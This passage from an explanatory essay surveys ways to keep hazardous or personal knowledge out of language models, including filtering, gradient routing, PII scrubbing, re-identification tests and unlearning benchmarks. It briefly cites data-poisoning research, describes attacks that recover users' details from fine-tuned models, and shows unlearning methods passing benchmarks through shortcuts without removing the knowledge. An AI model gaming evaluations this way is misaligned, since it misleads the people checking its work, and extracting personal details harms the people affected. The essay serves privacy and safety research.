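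Rathi and Radford found that token filtering could remove as much medical knowledge as document filtering while preserving more biology. A later comparison in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) is less favourable to token filtering. In models with about a billion weights, token filtering raised the loss on correct answers to medical questions by 3.04, compared with 1.27 for document filtering, but it also raised the loss on biology questions by 1.01, compared with 0.44. The ratio of intended to unintended damage was about three to one for both filters. *DETER* used different settings from Rathi and Radford's and did not compare the filters at equal damage to medicine.

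Token filtering also depends heavily on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels, a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Further errors mattered less because most of the benefit was already gone. The flips also made the filter remove harmless tokens, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of missing target tokens.

Their remedy for a poor classifier is to lower its threshold so that it deletes more text. This removes nearly all of the target but leaves some text on every other subject, which a large enough model can still learn from. But every model in that experiment lost some ability outside medicine, and the approach needs more compute.

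### Training methods that tolerate wrong labels

Another approach is to assume that some target text will get through and try to control where the model stores what it learns from that text. In *gradient routing*, the developer reserves a small part of the network for the target. When the model reads text labelled as target, the training step changes mainly that part. The developer deletes that part after training.

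*Gradient Routing* (2024) tested the effect of incomplete labels by training a 28-million-weight model on children's stories. The target was any story that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, about a fifth of the total. When the researchers labelled only some of these stories, gradient routing removed more of the target than filtering did. When they labelled all of them, filtering was more reliable. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

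A larger test used a model with 700 million weights and routed only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to the reserved part. Deleting that part at first hurt the model's performance on ordinary text more than on virology, so the researchers repaired the model with some further training on ordinary text. After the repair and a brief exposure to two papers from the WMDP forget set, the model's loss was 0.18 higher than before the deletion on papers from that set and 0.03 higher on ordinary text. Almost all the difference remained when the researchers left the 20 tokens out of the measurement, so the effect had spread to related words that nobody had labelled.

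*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a stricter version called *selective gradient masking*. Text labelled as target can change only the reserved part of the model. During training on text labelled as safe, the model runs with the reserved part switched off. Unlabelled text, which may include missed target documents, can change any part of the model.

Missed documents do little harm under this method because, once the reserved part of the network has begun to specialise in the target, an unlabelled target document updates that part the most. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the size of the updates in each part.

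They trained models on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. To measure how much knowledge escaped into the rest of the network, they compared each result with ordinary models that had seen known amounts of Spanish:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much}}{\text{Spanish tokens that the labels missed}}$$

In one run, the labels missed 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens. The model learned as much from those tokens as an ordinary model would from 965,000, so leakage was about 0.7%. With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. A filter would have had to catch about 99.87% of the Spanish to match that run.

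Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, but current models are thousands of times larger. Spanish is an easy target because most of its words do not occur in English.

To test their method on a harder boundary, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They compared the method with a narrow filter, which deleted biology articles, and a broad one, which also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Their method left the model worse at biology than either filter did. On the neighbouring subjects, the model did better than with the broad filter but worse than with the narrow one. The method needed 5% to 6% more compute than unfiltered training to reach the same level of general knowledge. The researchers measured only how well the models predicted text, because models of this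 size can't answer the WMDP questions well enough for a useful test.

### How much does a missed document teach?

One missed name in a published court filing can expose a person completely. A model, however, may learn almost nothing from one missed virology paper among a billion documents, because models usually have to be trained on a fact several times, in varied wording, before they can use it. By this argument, a filter can succeed with a recall that would be unacceptable for redaction.

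*Deep Ignorance* gives some support to this view, because its filters let some target documents through and the models still scored at chance on one test. But the unfiltered model hadn't learned much of the subject either. Although it was trained on all the data, it scored only about 24% on the multiple-choice questions after the usual correction for guessing. The few documents the filters missed were therefore unlikely to raise a filtered model's score noticeably.

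Other results suggest that even a small amount of missed data can undermine a filter. In Shilov and colleagues' Spanish experiment, ordinary filtering lost much of its effect when it missed even a few of the Spanish stories. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, learned basic French from short French passages inside them. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained models from scratch that completed deleted passages word for word because the filter had missed near-duplicates.

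These cases involve different kinds of knowledge. Every Spanish story teaches the same common words and grammar, so a small sample covers much of what there is to learn. Hazardous biology consists of many separate facts, so a few papers cover only a few of them. But if the danger lies in one decisive fact, a single clear account may be enough to teach it, particularly if other websites have copied that account.

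Which documents the filter misses also matters. The 20,000 documents left in the invented example are almost as many as the 24,453 papers in the WMDP forget set. If they are a random sample of the target, the model is trained on a little material about each part of it. But the model may be trained on nearly everything written about a technique if the keyword list omits that technique entirely. Random label flips, like those in Rathi and Radford's experiment, simulate only random misses.

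Larger models may need more accurate filters. Shilov and colleagues conclude that they do, based on research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents to change a model's behaviour. The number of planted documents needed stayed roughly constant as models and their training collections grew, but a filter that misses a fixed share of documents leaves more of them in a larger collection. The comparison is imperfect, because an attacker designs every planted document to teach the same behaviour, while missed documents cover many different facts.

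Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, up to 1.8 billion weights, but they warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that slip through. None of these experiments shows how many missed documents would restore a hazardous capability in a model as large as those companies now release. To find out, a developer would have to train several large models on the same data, each with a different known number of target documents left in.

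### Personal details

Personal details are more like the names in a court filing. A model can repeat someone's email address without understanding any subject, and one correct answer is enough to harm that person. Developers who train models on customer conversations or medical notes therefore often *scrub* the data first, using a detector to replace names, addresses and other identifiers with placeholders.

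Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, concluded that scrubbing reduces leaks but doesn't prevent them. They cite a detector for clinical text that found 97% of names but only 80% of care unit numbers. A missed detail leaks only if the model memorises it and somebody gets the model to output it, whereas in a released document it would be public immediately.

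Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, measured how often this happens without scrubbing. They took medical and legal questions from Reddit, assigned them to invented users, and added requests that involved personal details, such as editing an email to a doctor. After training a model with 7 billion weights on these conversations, they tried to recover the users' details. Their attacker could see the probabilities that the model gave to possible next words. The table shows how often the right answer was among the attacker's best 50 guesses for the medical conversations:

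| What the attacker knows | Detail sought | Before training on the conversations | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's name | City | 11.1% | 15.7% |
| The user's name | Email address | 7.9% | 15.9% |
| The user's name | Date of birth | 0% | 0.2% |
| The conversation with personal details redacted | City | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| The conversation with personal details redacted | Email address | 9.0% | 20.8% |
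| The conversation with personal details redacted | Date of birth | 0% | 2.6% |

The "before" column shows what an attacker could guess anyway, since many people live in large cities and use their names in their email addresses. The increase is what the model learned from the conversations. The redacted conversations show that if a company releases redacted documents but trains a model on the originals, readers may be able to use the model to fill in some of the gaps.

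Fifty guesses is a lot to allow an attacker. With five guesses and only a name, training raised the success rate for email addresses from 2.5% to 4.6%. But the risk increased with model size. When the attacker had a short summary of the user's problem, training did not raise the five-guess rate for email addresses in a model with 3 billion weights, but raised it by about 5 percentage points in the 7-billion-weight model and 14 points in one with 14 billion weights.

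Furukawa and Oprea then scrubbed the conversations with Presidio, the Microsoft tool that missed court case numbers in the European judgments. Presidio left nearly half of the location mentions unmasked. It also missed some street addresses and ZIP codes and masked medication quantities as dates of birth.

Scrubbing also made the model less useful. Some tasks require a model to use personal details the user has just supplied, such as a name in a letter. The model trained on scrubbed data often wrote a placeholder instead. Only 64% of its answers to such medical requests and 85% of its answers to legal ones contained no placeholders, compared with 100% for the model trained on the original conversations.

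The recovery rates in the table come from models trained on unscrubbed conversations, so they don't show how often a model would reveal the details that Presidio missed. They can give a rough estimate if the missed details are as easy to recover as the others. For example, a clinic's data might contain 10,000 patients' email addresses, of which the scrubber misses 500. If training raises the five-guess success rate by 2.1 percentage points, an attacker who knows all the names could recover about 10 more addresses than by guessing alone. Publishing the scrubbed data itself would expose all 500.

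The experiment also made memorisation easier than it would be in a web-scale collection. Training used each conversation five times, and the researchers made sure the details appeared in the assistant's replies, which the model is directly trained to produce. A model gets much less training on a detail mentioned once among billions of documents. But *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites large-scale studies in which memorisation increased with both repetition and model size, so a larger model may retain a detail that a smaller one does not.

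Differential privacy doesn't depend on detecting personal details, but when Lukas and colleagues applied it at the sentence level to versions of GPT-2, about 3% of the personal details still leaked. Sentence-level protection limits what a model learns from any single sentence, but many sentences can repeat the same detail.

Scrubbing also leaves in details that aren't on its list, such as "mayor of Arden". *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* therefore compares scrubbing with rewriting the text to remove whatever makes a person distinctive. The comparison uses planted personal details that are not conventional identifiers.

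## How can anyone check that the boundary was drawn in the right place?

Suppose a clinic tells its annotators and its software to look for patients' names and dates. The software finds 95% of the ones the annotators marked, so the clinic reports a recall of 95%. If the software overlooks "Mayor of Arden", that doesn't count as a miss, because the clinic never told anyone to look for it.

This check is circular. The annotators and the software follow the same instructions, so a gap in the instructions leads to the same gap in the answer key and the output. If the software finds nothing beyond what the instructions cover, then:

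$$\text{actual recall} = \text{measured recall} \times \text{coverage}$$

Coverage is the share of all identifying details that the instructions include. If the instructions include only names and dates, and these make up 80% of the details that could identify a patient, software that finds 95% of the names and dates has found 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of all identifying details. The clinic would still measure 95% if coverage were only 50%. At Texas Children's, researchers noticed the gaps in their answer key only because language models had removed terms that the annotators left unmarked.

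Measured precision can mislead in the same way. If the instructions wrongly include all occupations, deleting a job title that a researcher needs to study occupational disease counts as correct.

To find such errors, someone has to judge the result without relying on the instructions. They can try to do what the removal was meant to prevent, or try to use the knowledge that remains.

### An intruder who doesn't need the list

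The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recommends the first approach, which it calls the *motivated intruder* test. An organisation asks whether someone who wants to identify a person in the released data is likely to succeed. The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* describes an intruder who is reasonably competent and can search the internet, libraries and public records, use AI chatbots, question people who know the person, or advertise for information. The organisation should also consider stalkers and estranged partners, who start with private knowledge, and, for valuable data, intruders with specialist skills or a willingness to break the law.

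The release fails the test if an intruder recognises Ruth Hale, whatever the clinic's recall was. The intruder might recognise her from "mayor of Arden", which reveals a gap in the instructions, or from a leftover "Ruthie", which is a missed item.

Organisations can run the test themselves or hire outsiders, who may know of data sources and techniques that staff have overlooked. Organisations should reassess the risk when new attacks appear, when someone publishes data that could be linked to theirs, or before they give new recipients access. In the ICO's example, a public authority releases the same kind of statistics about a programme for three years but refuses in the fourth. By then the programme has fewer participants, a high-profile event involving them has given people a reason to identify them, and media reports and inquiries have made more information public.

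Under the guidance, an intruder identifies someone only if they have some certainty that the data is about one person and not another. An educated guess does not count as an identification, even if it turns out to be right.

### Testing a risk threshold

*Advancing data science in drug development through an innovative computational framework* explains that the European Medicines Agency and Health Canada, two regulators that publish clinical trial reports, both use a maximum re-identification risk of 0.09. That is about one in 11, so in the simplest case each patient's remaining details must match those of about ten other people.

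A company calculates this risk from quasi-identifiers, which include public details such as a date of birth and details that acquaintances know, such as a medical history. Someone must first decide which details to include, and any they leave out don't raise the calculated risk. The threshold is therefore as circular as a recall score until someone tries to re-identify people from the finished report.

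*Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* (Branson, Good and colleagues, 2020) describes such an attack. The report covered a trial of an eye drop for diabetic patients having cataract surgery. A Canadian firm generalised or deleted details until its upper estimate of the re-identification risk was no more than 0.09. A separate US firm then tried to name the 500 American participants, using methods such as social media searches, death records and freedom of information requests.

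After about 145 hours of work, the US firm had six suspected matches, four from death records and two from social media. It rated its confidence below 20% for four and below 40% for the other two. If those ratings were accurate, the expected number of correct matches was below two. Nobody verified them, because the manufacturer held only coded data and would have had to ask each trial site.

This is good evidence about one report that experts had anonymised, but patients with a rare disease might be easier to find. The investigators bought no commercial data, broke no laws, and worked before language models could search the web. They spent about 24 hours on each suspected match, while Lermen and colleagues later paid $1 to $4 for each automated attempt to name a forum user.

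Tests that use hired strangers may also underestimate the risk of identification by acquaintances. Branson and colleagues cite an intruder test on tables from the 2011 UK census in which all but one of the claimed identifications involved people the intruders knew. The intruders were right in 61% of their claims about themselves or their families and 36% of those about neighbours.

Reported success rates also need careful reading. Branson and colleagues report that 23% of Sweeney's hospital matches were verified, or eight out of 35. But a journalist had reached only those eight people, so the other 27 matches were unchecked rather than shown to be wrong.

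Many companies have never calculated the risk. EMA's *Analysis of clinical reports published in the context of Policy 0070* covers 29 medicines that were neither generic nor for rare diseases. The companies calculated the risk for two of them and relied on qualitative judgement for 26.

### Can readers spot the real names?

When a hospital replaces identifiers with surrogates, it relies on readers being unable to tell which names are real. In one experiment, researchers ran a typical detector on notes from two healthcare organisations and replaced what it found with invented details. Four readers, two from the institution that had produced the notes and two from outside, then searched 200 of the documents for real identifiers the detector had missed.

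On average, the readers found 27% of the missed identifiers, and 37% of their picks were correct. They found 45% of the organisation names but only 9% of the ages. They found 23% of the patients' names, and 57% of their picks in that category were correct. Insiders found 32% of all missed identifiers, compared with 22% for outsiders.

Surrogates therefore hid roughly 70% of the misses, and *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* gives the same figure. But according to the same paper, programs usually replace a name with the same surrogate every time, which makes a single miss more revealing. If "Ruth Hale" becomes "Mary Cole" everywhere except in one sentence, a reader who notices the mismatch can connect the real name to the whole record.

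The experiment measured how well missed identifiers stay hidden. It did not test whether the hospitals had chosen the right categories to redact. For example, recognising a patient from her life story would not have counted as identifying her.

### Items, records and people

Even with a sound answer key, the result depends on what the evaluator counts. Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, distinguish between counting every missed identifier and counting the documents that contain at least one. An evaluator could also count the patients who have at least one missed identifier in their files. Suppose 20 patients have five letters each, every letter contains ten identifiers, and a detector misses ten of the 1,000, each in a different patient's file. Its recall is 99%, but it misses an identifier in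 10% of the letters and for 50% of the patients.

The number of patients is the most useful of the three for a decision about release, although it doesn't show how many could be identified. Ford and colleagues point out that part of a name or a date of birth is usually not enough to identify someone.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as finding an identifier. Heider and Meystre compare three rules. Suppose the identifier is "Ruth Hale". *Partial* matching accepts a detector's output even if it marks only "Ruth". *Exact* matching requires the same first and last characters, so it rejects both "Ruth" and "Ms Ruth Hale". *Fully contained* matching rejects "Ruth" but accepts "Ms Ruth Hale", which suits privacy best because only marking "Ruth" leaves part of the name visible.

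Their evaluation tool can also calculate *F2*, which gives recall more weight than F1 does:

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P+R}$$

A program with 99% precision and 85% recall has the same F1 as one with 85% precision and 99% recall. The second program, which finds more identifiers, has an F2 of 0.96, compared with 0.87 for the first.

Accuracy, the share of all words that a program classifies correctly, is a much worse guide. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025) reports that Presidio classified 92% of the words in a set of discharge summaries correctly. Yet Presidio missed 20% of the identifying words, and only 34% of the words it removed were identifying. Its accuracy was high because most words in a medical record don't identify anyone.

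### What over-removal costs

Precision treats the loss of "the" and the loss of a drug name as equal errors. Aghakasiri and colleagues therefore had a computer scientist and a physician review 500 wrong removals by each of several programs and decide which had changed clinically relevant information. The table shows the results for 204 referral letters to rheumatologists. The last column extends each sample to all of the program's wrong removals:

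| Program | Words wrongly removed | Clinically relevant share of the sample | Estimated relevant words lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 2,404 | 17.8% | 430 |
| Deidentify, modified | 18,485 | 4.4% | 810 |
| ClinicalBERT with Presidio | 29,609 | 2.8% | 830 |

Llama's errors were the most likely to matter, but it made so few that it probably lost the least medical information. Seeing this requires both precision and the physicians' percentages. The physicians rated most of the relevant losses as serious, including 67 of the 89 in Llama's sample.

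An existing automatic measure was a poor substitute for the physicians. It compares the disease codes predicted from a note before and after de-identification, so it can miss the loss of a patient's family history or job. On the referral letters, its correlation with human judgement was −0.34. Aghakasiri and colleagues' measure, which uses a language model to judge whether each passage has lost clinical meaning, had a correlation of 0.78 on the letters but only 0.40 on discharge summaries. They tested it on just 20 documents.

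### Passing an unlearning test without unlearning

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that researchers can rarely retrain a large model for comparison, so they rely on proxy measures, for which there is no common standard.

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, reviewed 72 papers and found that 82% used one set of questions about what to forget and another about what to keep. If the two sets look different enough, a method can pass by detecting which set a question came from.

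Thaker and colleagues demonstrated this on TOFU with a filter that refuses to answer whenever the full name of a forgotten author appears in the question or the answer. Without changing the model, it correctly handled at least 99.7% of the questions about those authors and all of the questions about the others. It would miss a description such as "the mayor of Arden". Another method, ECO, uses a classifier to separate questions about knowledge to remove from questions about knowledge to keep. Its classifier for WMDP relied on the word "college", which was in a phrase that the test software added to many of the questions about knowledge to keep. Without that phrase, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing.

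They then mixed the two sides of the boundary. When they asked about a forgotten author and a remembered one in the same prompt, one model refused to answer either question and another system answered both. In a test of general knowledge, they replaced one wrong option in each question with "SARS-CoV-2". The swap should not make a question harder, and the original model generally did better. The model edited with RMU dropped about 28 percentage points, to near chance. *BLUR* (2025) turns such mixed questions into a benchmark.

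### Questions close to the boundary

Another proposal is to test whether the model keeps the knowledge closest to what was removed. RippleBench measured damage at many distances from the removed knowledge, and newer tests mostly use the questions closest to it.

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SUITE, a test that covers four topics, including the 1986 Challenger disaster. For each topic, SUITE includes questions about 25 facts, posed directly, in reverse and through clues that don't name the topic, with 15 wordings of each question. A fact counts as forgotten only if none of the model's answers reveals it.

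The kept questions come in 16 levels of closeness to the target. The closest are about topics such as the shuttle Challenger's first flight. Others share only a word with the target, such as a question about the depth of the ocean's Challenger Deep, or only a sentence pattern, such as a question about how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres.

Peleg and colleagues first edited a small Llama model using only direct questions about the disaster and related facts to keep, as in an older benchmark. The original model had answered 44% of the closest kept questions correctly. The table shows the results after the edits:

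| Method | Target facts revealed, older test | Target facts revealed, SUITE | Closest kept questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| NPO | 16% | 96% | 16% |
| RMU | 4% | 100% | 0% |

Training examples that marked the boundary more finely reduced the share of facts revealed after NPO from 96% to 12%. RMU still left 100%.

One language model wrote the rewordings for training and another wrote those for testing, so a model could not pass by learning the style of the training rewordings. But both used the same 25 facts. If the researchers had left out an important fact about the disaster, neither the training nor the test would have covered it. SUITE therefore reduces the dependence on wording but not on the specification.

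Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, had GPT-5.2 sort the WMDP questions into 25 categories per field and write four harmless expert-level questions for each. After RMU, Zephyr-7B lost only one percentage point on general knowledge and three on school and college biology, but its score on the new biology questions fell from 98% to 47%.

The new questions may be easier than intended. An unedited Llama 3 8B answered all 100 of the biology questions correctly but scored only 75% on school and college biology, so the wording may have given away some answers. Only language models checked the biology questions. A human expert also checked the cybersecurity questions, and Zephyr's score on those fell by a similar amount, from 96% to 46%.

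### A check for Ruth Hale

Suppose Ruth Hale asks a developer to make a chatbot forget her cancer. They agree on a statement of purpose: nobody should be able to learn from the model that she had cancer or how doctors treated it, but the model should keep what it knows about her work and about cancer in general. The check could then go as follows:

1. One team writes the specification and the forget set. A second team sees the statement of purpose but not the specification, and writes the test.
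2. The second team includes questions just inside and just outside the target.
3. Two reviewers from neither team independently mark each question "remove" or "keep" before anyone runs the edited model.
4. A third reviewer settles disagreements by a written rule. If an answer states the illness or treatment, it must go. If it only supports an inference, it must go unless readers can easily find the same fact elsewhere.
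5. Several intruders try to learn about Hale's health using the model and the web, while others use the web alone.

These questions might be in the test:

| Question | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What illness did the mayor of Arden have in 2024? | remove | asks for the illness without her name |
| Why did Tom Hale's mother go to hospital? | remove | reaches the illness through her son |
| How did Ruth Hale vote on the new cancer ward? | keep | concerns her work, despite the words it contains |
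| What are the side effects of chemotherapy? | keep | general medical knowledge |
| Which council meetings did Ruth Hale miss in May? | keep, after a dispute | supports an inference, but is in the public minutes |

The developer then looks for the cause of each leak. If the specification doesn't cover the leaked information, the target was wrong. If the specification covers it but the forget set doesn't, the first team missed an item. If the forget set covers it too, the edit failed. The developer adds the reviewers' rulings to the specification and has the second team write new questions for the next round, because the old ones are no longer independent.

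Researchers have tried several of these steps separately. Branson and colleagues kept the attackers apart from the people who had anonymised the report. Peleg and colleagues used near-miss questions on both sides of the boundary, and organisers of medical competitions have long settled disagreements between annotators. Furukawa and Oprea compared what an attacker could guess about people before and after a model learned their details. Three steps remain proposals: hiding the specification from the people who write the test, comparing human intruders with and without access to an unlearned model, and running the full cycle of rulings, revision and fresh questions. The Texas researchers revised their instructions after studying the errors, but tested the new instructions on the same notes.

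The procedure would cost too much to run for every request, and it would reveal Hale's illness to everyone who works on it. A developer could instead run it on invented people whose details the model has learned, or on requests from a few volunteers.

### Who decides what counts as a miss?

Developers have a reason to define a miss narrowly, because doing so improves their results. The person who asks for removal may define it too broadly. For example, Hale might want the model to forget her absences from council meetings, which voters have a right to know about.

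People who might be harmed can recognise dangers that others overlook. The ICO warns that these people's sense of what is sensitive may differ from the organisation's, and suggests consulting patient groups, trade unions or other representatives. Ford and colleagues describe public workshops in Scotland about the personal details in hospital discharge summaries. Participants thought some information was too detailed to share unless the research needed it, including the ages of a patient's children, which Safe Harbor would allow.

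The people who rely on the remaining information should judge what counts as removing too much, as the physicians did for the referral letters. If the two groups disagree, the decision should go to someone who neither wrote the specification nor benefits from a good score.

Checking the boundary is harder when the knowledge is dangerous, because publishing what a model should forget could spread it. Specialists have to decide in private what falls inside the boundary, but they can publish how often they disagreed. If they disagree about a fifth of the questions near the boundary, a difference of a few points between two unlearning methods may depend on whose decisions the evaluator used.
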